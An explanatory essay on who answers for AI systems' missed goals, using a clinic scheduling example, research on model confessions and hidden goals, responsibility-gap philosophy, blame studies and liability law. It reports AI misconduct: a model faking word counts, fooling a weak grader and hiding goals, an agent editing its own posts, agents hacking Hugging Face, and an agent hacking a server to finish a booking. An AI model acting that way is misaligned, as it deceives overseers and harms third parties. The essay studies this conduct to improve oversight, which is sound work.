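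OpenAI made this separation because the reward for a main answer has to combine many goals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and what users like. A model may score well by appearing to meet a goal that it has missed. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its working notes that exact counts were hard and that it should approximate. It then put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, as if it had counted. In its confession, it said that it had tried to alternate the counts and failed.

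The confession is a better guide than the letter to how the attempt went. The user had at least two goals, a charming letter and a strict pattern, and the model reported that it had described the sport as requested but missed the pattern. The labels in the letter would have hidden the missed pattern from a user who didn't count.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This seems to be a share of all answers, so the share of violations that the model failed to confess must be higher. For example, if the model broke an instruction in half of its answers, it failed to confess 8.8% of its violations.

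An average can also hide a bad result on a particular test. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model confessed at least half the time when it misbehaved in 11 of 12 evaluations, so in the remaining one it usually did not. Across five tests of hallucination, in which a model states something false as fact, the model hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of cases and hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9%, so it did not admit about 7% of its hallucinations. In another 11% of cases, it confessed to a hallucination that had not happened. More than a fifth of its confessions in these tests were therefore false, and a clinic that received false alarms that often might stop reading the reports. These calculations are approximate because the published shares add up to only 95.3%.

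OpenAI also trained a model with a weak grader that was easy to fool. The model learned to fool it in the main answers, which scored higher with the weak grader but lower with a stronger one. The same weak grader scored the confessions, but these became more accurate, until the model was confessing to nearly all its failures. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a consistent story. The result is encouraging because developers often have no better grader. But the explanation gives a reason to expect honesty only while lying well is harder than admitting the failure, which may change as models improve. OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept.

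OpenAI found that when the model failed to confess, it was usually confused, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because it had not noticed its mistake. The clinic's system could easily have the same problem. It should be able to report that the mean wait was 23.5 days against a target of 20. But if it chose the 30/70 split because it overestimated the effect of an hour of overtime in B, it could sincerely report that no better split was available. The manager could then learn from the confession that the system missed the target by 3.5 days, without learning that half a day of that was avoidable.

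Li and colleagues instead tried to get models to admit to a goal they were hiding. They used 385 school-level questions to train GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges. In half of these, the model gave a wrong answer and then admitted it when asked. The researchers then gave the model longer tasks with a secret second goal. In one, it had to book flights for conference visitors, with hidden instructions to use only American Airlines, even though other flights were far cheaper, and to keep this secret.

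After each task, the researchers asked whether the model had a hidden objective. They scored the answers with an F1 score, which is 1 if a test catches every case without false alarms. Ordinary GPT-4.1 never admitted to a hidden goal and scored 0. After the training, the average score was 0.98. The trained model also revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its hidden goal, depending on the task, while the ordinary model revealed none.

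An AI system's disclosure that it was also pursuing another goal could help explain some shortfalls. Someone who looked only at the cost of the flights might think the agent was bad at finding cheap ones. If the agent discloses that it was also trying to favour one airline, the high cost looks like a trade-off between two goals, one of which the customer never chose. In the clinic, a similar disclosure could show whether someone had told the system to favour patients in B.

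However, the answers were about what the researchers had told the model to do, and it admitted to hidden goals whether or not it had achieved them. The trained model was also less obedient to the system's operator. When a user's instruction conflicted with the operator's, it followed the operator 61% of the time, compared with 72% for the ordinary model. Some of its extra honesty may come from lower obedience, since the operator had told it to keep the secret. Li and colleagues think this contributed but was probably not the main cause. Organisations could avoid the loss of obedience by leaving the working agent unchanged and using the trained model only to answer questions about the agent's records. In the researchers' tests, this worked less well but still far better than asking an ordinary model.

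Li and colleagues also checked what kind of honesty the training teaches. They took difficult questions to which the model consistently gave the same wrong answer. Training the model to correctly call those answers false mostly failed to produce the wider honesty. Training it to call them true, as it apparently believed, worked better. So the training seems to make the model's reports match its beliefs rather than the facts, and a model with false beliefs can't correct them by confessing. The hidden goals in these tests were written into the model's instructions. A system may find it harder to describe a goal it picked up by accident in training.

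### Whether a confession is an answer or a log

Answerability requires the reasons for what a system did, which a log doesn't record. A confession goes further than a log by comparing what the system did with what it was supposed to do, but OpenAI notes that confessions focus on whether the model broke an instruction, not on how it arrived at its response.

For the clinic, a good confession would report that the system met the targets for overtime and for the difference between districts, but missed the target for the mean wait. Under judgement calls, it might add that the instructions did not specify which target to relax. That would be the most useful line, because the manager could act on it. The confession still wouldn't explain why the system gave B 70 hours instead of 60.

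Suppose the manager asks why B got 70 hours, and the system replies that it expected overtime to shorten the wait more in B. The manager could test this by running a copy of the system with a lower estimate for B. If the copy still gives B 70 hours, the stated reason probably had little effect on the choice. If it gives B fewer hours, the reason did guide the timetable, and that seems close enough to answerability for most practical purposes. The manager can correct the estimate without deciding whether the system deserves blame for it.

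A confession or a tested reason does not amount to accountability. OpenAI deliberately removed the bad consequences of confessing. Similarly, American pilots who promptly report an accidental breach of the rules can often avoid a penalty, because regulators would rather learn about the mistake than punish it. The manager and the directors are the ones who must face consequences, and others can use the confession as evidence when questioning them.

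If the clinic drops whichever supplier's system confesses most often, suppliers will have a reason to build systems that confess less. The clinic needs ordinary logs that the system can't alter, so that someone can check the confessions. The agent in AISI's exercise edited its own posts, and an agent that can do that could presumably edit its own records too.

### Judging the process and judging the result

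Once the directors have the records, they can judge the clinic on how well it made its decisions or on how good the result was. Psychologists call the first process accountability and the second outcome accountability. The experiments on outcome bias showed that people who know how things turned out find it hard to judge the decision separately. The choice between the two kinds of accountability also affects how people behave beforehand, because they know what others will judge them on.

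In a 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that making people accountable doesn't always make them think better. People who know what their audience wants to hear tend to shift towards it, and those who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they did. People are most likely to think carefully and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience cares more about accuracy and how people reach their decisions than about any particular outcome. So the directors should tell the manager at the start that they will ask for reasons, and avoid hinting at the split they prefer.

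Outcome accountability can also make it harder to give up on a failing plan. In a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, students put a company's money into a product that then sold badly. Those who expected to be assessed on how they made their decisions put less additional money into the product than those who expected to be assessed on the results. A manager who fears being judged on the 20 days might similarly stick to a bad timetable in the hope that it will eventually work.

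But later evidence favours judging people by outcomes in some settings. Welton Chang and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability during a ten-month tournament. Forecasters judged on their accuracy made better predictions than those judged on their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. However, those judged on their reasoning were better at sharing knowledge that helped others. Forecasters judged on both were more accurate than those judged on reasoning alone, and better at sharing knowledge than those judged on accuracy alone.

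One difference is that the forecasters made many predictions and could learn from the results. The clinic's directors could likewise judge the manager mostly on process after the first three months, when one flu outbreak might explain the result, and give more weight to waiting times after two years. They should be wary of judging only process for long, because a manager can follow every procedure and write excellent reports without shortening the wait.

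To judge the process, the directors also need some idea of what a good process looks like. Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI*, review five ways of resolving conflicts between values such as accuracy, privacy and fairness. They compare the methods by argument and don't test them on real projects. The clinic could adapt each of them:

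| Method | What the clinic might do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Let the most important value win | Keep the waits equal whatever happens to the mean | Leaves no room for balance |
| Accept a loss in one value to reduce a risk, then add safeguards | Allow a larger difference, but telephone patients in B to find urgent cases | People may misjudge the risks, or the safeguards may be inadequate |
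| Map how each design affects each value | Chart the possible splits before choosing targets | The chart gets complicated as options multiply |
| Score the options and add up the weighted scores | Combine the mean wait and the difference into one number | The scores and weights can be subjective |
| Test the decision against moral conditions | Ask whether the chosen split meets all of them | Different people may reach different verdicts |

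Sanderson and colleagues think no method will suit every organisation. They recommend looking for conflicts at the start of a project, then setting priorities or weights, and then recording the justification. Looking for conflicts early would probably have helped the clinic most.

The last method in the table comes from medical ethics, where it is part of an approach called principlism. Anyone who overrides one value for the sake of another must meet six conditions:

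- They have a stronger justification for the value they put first.
- Overriding the other value has a realistic chance of achieving its purpose.
- No alternative is morally preferable.
- They infringe the other value as little as the purpose allows.
- They minimise the bad effects.
- They treat the people affected impartially.

The clinic gave up its target for the mean wait to keep waits similar across the districts. The 30/70 split fails at least two of the conditions, because a better split was available and the clinic missed the target by more than equality required. The 40/60 split does better, but it might still fail the condition about bad effects if the clinic did nothing for urgent patients.

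The hardest condition to assess is whether equality had the stronger justification. Sanderson and colleagues point out that developers can appeal to different moral theories and make different trade-offs. If the clinic wants the greatest total benefit, and counts a day's wait as equally bad for everyone, it should give all the overtime to A. If it wants to help whoever is worst off, it should make the waits equal. Neither theory justifies a 40/60 split. A manager who chose 40/60 and reported that "we put the worst-off first" would have given the wrong reason, and the directors could see this from a table of waiting times. The real reason would be something like "we wanted the shortest mean wait that kept the districts within 2 days of each other", and the manager would then have to explain why 2 days was the right limit.

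### When a missed standard stops a release

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, planned for October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

OpenAI seems to have treated staying within scope as a hard limit. With a weighted score, a large enough gain in capability could have made up for the failure. The decision also resembles the advice in the expert group's guidelines not to go ahead with a system in an unacceptable form. That advice still allows a developer to release a later version that meets the standard.

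This decision would be difficult to judge by its result. If OpenAI was right, the main benefit is harm that never happened, which nobody can observe, while the losses from delaying the product are easy to see. Outsiders would have to judge the process instead, by asking how often the model went outside its scope, what rate OpenAI would have accepted, and whether OpenAI chose that rate before the tests. The timing also matters for future releases, because a company that defines "reliably" after seeing the results may be cautious this time and less cautious when a competitor is ahead.

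The model OpenAI shelved fell short of the standard, so OpenAI did not meet its goal, and it may deserve criticism for how it trained the model. But it also deserves some credit for keeping the shortfall from reaching the public, much as a manager who warns patients about a longer wait deserves credit even if the wait is partly the manager's fault.

### A report for the clinic

The clinic could report its own trade-off on a single page. A confession from the system might supply the results, but someone would also have to calculate what results were possible, because a shortfall means little without that comparison. That person can use what the clinic's records now show about overtime in each district.

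| | Target | Result | Best possible if the clinic met the other two targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean wait | 20 days | 23.5 days | 23 days |
| Difference between districts | At most 2 days | 1 day | 20 days |
| Weekly overtime | At most 100 hours | 100 hours | 145 hours |

The rest of the report might read:

- **What was feasible:** We could not have met all three targets. Of the 3.5 days by which we missed the target for the mean wait, 3 were unavoidable unless we used more overtime or let the districts drift further apart.
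- **What we chose:** We gave 30 hours of overtime a week to district A and 70 to district B. A split of 40 and 60 would have shortened the mean wait by half a day and kept the difference within 2 days.
- **Who chose it:** The scheduling manager set the targets without ranking them. The system proposed the split, and the manager approved it each week. The directors decided how much overtime the clinic could afford.
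- **Why:** The manager accepted a longer mean wait because neither district should wait much longer than the other. We have found no good reason for choosing 30 and 70 over 40 and 60. The system may have overestimated what overtime achieves in B, and we are testing this.
- **What happens next:** We will change to 40 and 60 this month and tell patients to expect about 22 days in A and 24 in B. We will contact anyone to whom we promised an appointment within 20 days. Before we set next year's targets, the directors will decide whether to pay for 145 hours, allow a larger difference or accept a mean wait of 23 days.

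## Who answers for the shortfall: developer, deployer, user or system

Everyone involved in the clinic's shortfall can blame someone else. The manager never asked for a 30/70 split, the directors may never have seen it, and the firm that built the system may not have known about districts A and B. The system itself can't pay compensation or be fired. Some philosophers think that in cases like this there may be nobody we can fairly hold responsible.

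### The responsibility gap

In 2004, Andreas Matthias imagined a lift in an office tower that learns from the building's traffic and tries to keep the total waiting time as short as possible. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argues roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
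2. The operator of an ordinary machine has this control as long as the machine works as the manual describes. If it doesn't, the manufacturer is responsible.
3. A machine that keeps learning changes its own rules while people are using it, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict or control what it does in a particular case.
4. So neither of them is responsible for what it does in that case.

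Matthias accepts that some ordinary accidents are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled Mars rover in a sandstorm, society bears the cost. He worries that learning machines will make such cases common, and he doesn't think giving up the machines is realistic.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues for a gap in a different way. He imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. This would be a war crime if a human did it. Sparrow holds that when an action comes from an agent's own ends, nobody else is responsible for it, so the more autonomous the weapon, the less we can blame its programmers or the officer who sent it. He adds that we can't hold the machine responsible either, because we can't punish it. Danaher (2017), in *How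 to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, calls this passage the classic statement of the argument. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, since fighting a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths.

### Replies to the argument

Matthias's first premise is plausible only if we are careful about what people have to control. The lift's manufacturer can't control whether the lift strands an executive next Tuesday, but it can decide whether the lift has a rule that nobody waits longer than ten minutes. Matthias admits in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but treats this as a separate point, though it may matter most to the stranded executive. Similarly, in negligence law, a defendant only needs to have been able to foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact way it came about, as The Business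 Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* explains.

The third premise also fits the clinic less well than the lift. A lift acts within seconds, but the manager saw each week's timetable before approving it. Many current systems, including most language models, also don't keep learning after release. This weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, because such systems can still surprise their developers.

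Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, concedes more to Matthias. In one of Porter's examples, a care home uses a robot to help residents stand up. One resident expresses his wishes in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the robot wrenches his shoulders. Porter accepts that nobody may have had enough control or knowledge to prevent this, but traces responsibility back to the decision to delegate the lifting to a robot. Those responsible include both the people who delegated it at the care home and those who designed and approved the robot. They are also to blame if they were negligent, or if the purpose of using the robot did not justify the risk.

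On this view there is always someone to question, though possibly nobody to blame. That seems right. If the care home chose a well-tested robot for a good reason, the resident is owed help and an explanation, and it is hard to see what we would gain by finding a culprit.

Sparrow's premise about autonomy seems too strong. A gang leader who orders a murder is responsible for it even though the killer acted freely. Schulzke replies in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. The clinic and its software supplier share no chain of command, so they have to rely on a contract, which one of them may have written in its own favor.

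Even if Sparrow is right about weapons, his conclusion doesn't extend to most missed goals. It may be wrong to kill people when nobody can answer for their deaths, but it isn't wrong to schedule appointments with software that might miss a target. One of his reasons is that relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible for the deaths and why they happened. A patient who waited 24 days has a similar but much weaker claim.

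Another reply is that people can close the gap by taking responsibility. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) cites Champagne and Tonkens, who argue that the supervisors and users of such machines should do this, particularly in the military. An officer might agree to answer for whatever a weapon does, much as Perdita accepted blame for the lost necklace, but before anything has gone wrong. A promise like this can create a duty to compensate people, but it is less clear that it can make someone blameworthy for an act they could not have prevented. People may also agree to it only because they need the job.

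### The moral crumple zone

After an accident with an automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over what the system did, while the technology keeps its reputation. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the front of a car, which is built to crumple in a crash and protect the people inside. The safety operator in the first fatal crash between a self-driving car and a pedestrian may be an example, if that person received more blame than their control over the car warranted.

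The clinic's manager is in a similar position. If the system produces one timetable at eight o'clock and staff need it by nine, approving it is little more than a formality, but the manager's name is on every approval. Sparrow expected something like this with weapons. He thought requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but that the increasing speed of battle would eventually make the human a hindrance.

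Whether an operator deserves blame for approving something depends on what they could see, how long they had to decide, and what would have happened if they had refused. A manager who could compare several timetables and reject the worst has far more control than one who could only click "approve" or leave the clinic without a timetable.

### How people divide the blame

Experiments suggest that people put the most blame on whoever chose the harmful means, even if that was an AI system. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told 50 people about an AI system that hacked into bank accounts after a user asked it to make money. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, giving the AI an average of 78 and the user 45. In a second study, where the user had ordered the hacking, the averages were 87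 for the user and 47 for the AI.

However, people blamed a human more than an AI for the same decision. In another version, an AI told a human to make money, and the human decided to hack the accounts. People rated the human's blame at 94, compared with 74 for an AI that had made the same decision.

Carro and Lagnado also tested a version of the story with a developer who had skipped safety tests and a user who left the system unsupervised. Participants judged the user less harshly than in the version without a developer, but their view of the AI hardly changed. When the researchers instead described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, the user's average blame fell from 50 to 28, even though the user had given the same instruction. The scales did not require one score to fall when another rose. A manager might therefore escape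 some blame by describing the software in more detail.

These stories always ended in harm, but *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) also varied the outcome. Its 513 participants read about Jarvis, who uses a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot, and either knew about the pollution or did not. In some versions many people fell ill because of a dry season, and in others heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody was hurt.

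Blame depended most on what Jarvis knew. But people blamed the robot less when its actions made people ill than when no one fell ill, which is the opposite of the usual pattern for humans. Stuart and Kneer's favoured explanation is that after real harm, people look for a human who is "really" responsible, whereas after a near miss they feel free to blame the robot. The effect was small and needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. It was barely statistically significant for the robot that knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant for the robot that did not know (p = 0.078).

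Lima and colleagues got a different result in two studies of bail decisions, with 200 participants each. People blamed AI systems and humans about equally for the same task, and expected both to justify their decisions. But they gave humans more of the forward-looking responsibilities, such as making sure a defendant's rights are protected. How people judge machines compared with humans evidently depends on the setting, so the clinic cannot use a single figure to predict how patients would react to its system.

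An AI system can't be a defendant, so a court can't assign it a share of the fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined how people reassign the AI's share when they can no longer blame it. They gave 199 Americans two stories each, such as one in which an AI system deleted business data. Acting as jurors, the participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that offered the AI, the user and the AI. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. The researchers then told all the participants that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

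Three participants began with the same division for one story, but changed it in different ways:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Company takes over the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Everyone's share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Victim and user take on more than that | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participants divided the fault again without the AI on the list. If the standard is that the company should take over the AI's share, blame shifted to the victim or the user in 73% of the answers that had originally blamed the AI. If everyone's share may grow in proportion, the figure is 27%. The lower figure is better evidence that people shift blame onto victims and users, because the higher one includes participants who only kept the other shares in the same ratio. Even the lower figure may be partly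 due to participants changing their minds, since no comparison group divided the fault again with the AI still on the list.

Managers disagree too. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports a Wharton School survey of more than 1,000 business leaders. About a quarter said the employee using the AI should answer for a serious mistake, another quarter named that employee's manager, and a similar share chose the company's risk team. Only about 10% named the supplier, and about as many were unsure. If an organisation hasn't decided who is responsible before a mistake happens, its staff will probably argue about it afterwards.

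None of these studies varies what an AI system tried to do independently of the outcome. Stuart and Kneer come closest, but they varied what the robot knew, and its aim was always to grow more potatoes. The studies also concern harm, or the risk of it, more than goals that a system missed. They therefore can't show whether people give a machine any credit for trying.

A more direct experiment could have some participants read about a scheduling system that either compared thousands of timetables or used the first one it found, with a final mean wait of either 20 or 23.5 days. Other participants would read the same stories about a human clerk. If people judged the clerk, but not the system, less harshly for making more effort, then "it tried" would be an excuse only for humans. Without such results, the clinic's directors can't assume that patients will judge a machine's failure as they would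 a clerk's.

### A goal pursued by forbidden means

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes them as trying to cheat on a security test. According to *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, OpenAI attributes the break-in to models that used "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

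The size of the shortfall is almost irrelevant in a case like this. The break-in would be unacceptable whether or not the agents completed their task. The clinic could face a smaller version of the same problem if its system reached a mean wait of 20 days by removing patients from the list whenever they were slow to answer a message. That system might meet all three targets and still have behaved far worse than one that ended at 23.5 days.

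OpenAI built the agents and ran them itself, so it could not blame a supplier or a customer. Its only defence was that the agents' behaviour was unpredictable. This particular attack may have been, but a company that tests how well its agents can hack has reason to expect that they might attack something outside the test. Whether OpenAI was negligent depends on the precautions it took and what others could reasonably have expected of it.

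Dickinson Wright reports that a nonprofit has sued OpenAI under a California law on computer access, arguing that the company can't escape the consequences by saying that "an AI did it". OpenAI is contesting the claim and points out that it published a technical report, slowed its development work and held back a model that did not meet its safety standards. Those steps may deserve credit, but they came too late to show that OpenAI had been careful enough beforehand.

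### What the law covers

Most of the relevant law applies only if someone has suffered damage. In 2022, a traveller asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounts for bereaved passengers. It wrongly told him he could pay full price and claim the discount within 90 days. When he took Air Canada to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own words. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument, treating the chatbot as part of the airline's website, and ordered the airline to pay.

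The traveller had lost money by relying on bad information. A patient might have a similar claim if the clinic's chatbot promised an appointment within 20 days and the patient turned down a free appointment elsewhere, then had to pay for urgent treatment. A patient who simply waited 24 days would probably have no loss for a court to compensate.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they weren't negligent. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after release, so the manufacturer of Matthias's lift could not escape liability merely by pointing out that the lift had learned. But the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data,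 not purely financial losses or disappointment. A patient might have a claim if defective scheduling software delayed an urgent appointment and the patient's illness got worse, but not for the 3.5 days alone.

In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. Under the bill, companies that build or run AI agents could face civil and criminal liability if the agents hack into other people's systems. It had not passed as of 9 November, according to Dickinson Wright. Existing hacking laws generally require someone to have acted knowingly or intentionally, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. Because the bill concerns forbidden methods, it could apply to an agent that achieved its goal, but not to a clinic that missed a target.

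Singapore has so far produced a discussion paper, published in May 2026 by lawyers and technologists convened by the country's media regulator, according to The Business Times. In one of the paper's examples, a personal assistant agent has to sign its user up for a class at midnight. The server that holds the user's data is down, so the agent hacks it and leaks other people's information. The agent's records show that it would normally have asked the user first, but it reasoned that she was asleep and the class might fill up.

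In the example, it is hard to say who owed a duty to the strangers whose data leaked, or which company's mistake caused the leak. These questions would not arise if the agent had merely failed to book the class, because no stranger would have been harmed. The article, by an official at Singapore's government technology agency, also warns against making companies pay regardless of fault, because careful and careless companies would then face the same liability. That seems only partly right, since a well-tested agent should cause fewer accidents and so cost its owner less.

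Nguyen and colleagues propose making negligent companies and users jointly and severally liable, so that a victim could collect all the compensation they are due from any one of the parties at fault. This would help victims if jurors shifted an AI system's blame onto a user who had no money, but not if they shifted it onto the victim.

A contract can cover a missed goal even when nobody is harmed, if the supplier guarantees a result. In English law, a customer can usually recover only a token sum for a breach that causes no loss, so a sensible clinic would have the contract specify a payment or discount if the goal is missed.

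Suppliers often want their customers to bear the liability. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers now makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. If a clinic is the customer, a term like that might prevent it from recovering money from its supplier. The term doesn't bind patients, who never agreed to it, so the clinic could have to compensate a patient for a fault in software it did not write.

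Sometimes no court is involved. Harvard Magazine describes a chatbot that New York City launched to help people run businesses. Among other things, the chatbot told them they could take a share of their workers' tips. It failed at its purpose, but the city had to answer only to the public. The hardest questions about the clinic's 3.5 days are also more likely to come from patients or a health authority than from a judge.

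### Dividing the 3.5 days

The clinic should answer to its patients for the whole shortfall, because it decided to use the system. Internally, the clinic should treat the half day that the system added differently from the 3 days that the other two targets made unavoidable.

The directors should answer first for the 3 days, because only they could have paid for the extra 45 hours of overtime. If they compared the options, they have a good defence in saying they had a better use for the money. That defence is poor if they accepted a public target of 20 days without asking what it would cost.

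The directors could object that the manager chose the target. If the manager had set it at 23 days, there would have been no 3-day shortfall, but no patient would have been seen sooner. The objection is fair as far as the shortfall goes, but it doesn't address the wait. The manager has to explain why the clinic announced 20 days, and the directors have to explain why patients waited longer than they would have with more overtime.

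The manager's share also depends on what the manager knew. If the manager discovered the conflict and kept quiet, both the manager and any directors who failed to ask should answer for all 3 days. Two people can each be fully answerable for the same 3 days, and their shares need to add up to 100% only when someone has to divide a bill between them.

Responsibility for the half-day shortfall depends mainly on testing. The software firm could have checked whether its system could find a good split without knowing anything about this clinic. It could have invented two districts, given the system the correct overtime figures, and seen whether it chose 40/60. If the system would have failed, the firm should answer for most of the half day. If it would have passed, the problem was probably a poor estimate, and after the first few months the clinic would have to show that it had kept the system's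 figures up to date.

The firm might point to a contract that makes the clinic solely responsible. The contract could settle who bears the cost, but it doesn't change who could have prevented the mistake.

If the software showed only one timetable, the manager deserves little blame for the half day, despite approving the 30/70 split every week. After several months of results, though, a competent manager would have asked to see alternatives.

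If the system can't answer for its share of the responsibility, that share has to be reassigned. Suppose the directors first assign 40% of the responsibility for the half day to the firm, 20% to the manager, 10% to themselves and 30% to the system, then accept that a machine can't answer for anything. Scaling up the other shares in proportion gives the firm 57%, the manager 29% and the directors 14%. Though seemingly neutral, this would make the manager a moral crumple zone, because it raises the manager's share by nearly half when nobody has learned anything new about what the manager did.

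The alternative is to give the system's whole share to one party. Nguyen and colleagues mention two arguments for making the company behind an AI system take this share. An employer is responsible for its employees' mistakes, and a manufacturer is responsible for defects in its products. Both arguments assign the share to the same company in Nguyen and colleagues' stories, but to different parties in the clinic. If the system is like an employee, it works for the clinic, and the directors' share rises to 40%. If it is like a product, the firm's share rises to 70%.

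The better comparison depends on what went wrong. If the system had the right figures and still chose 30/70, it was a faulty product, so the firm should take the system's share. If the clinic had given it outdated figures, the system was more like a badly briefed clerk, and the clinic should take that share.

None of the responsibility should go to the patients, even if those who missed appointments lengthened the wait for everyone else. Every clinic has patients who don't turn up, and a properly planned timetable allows for them.
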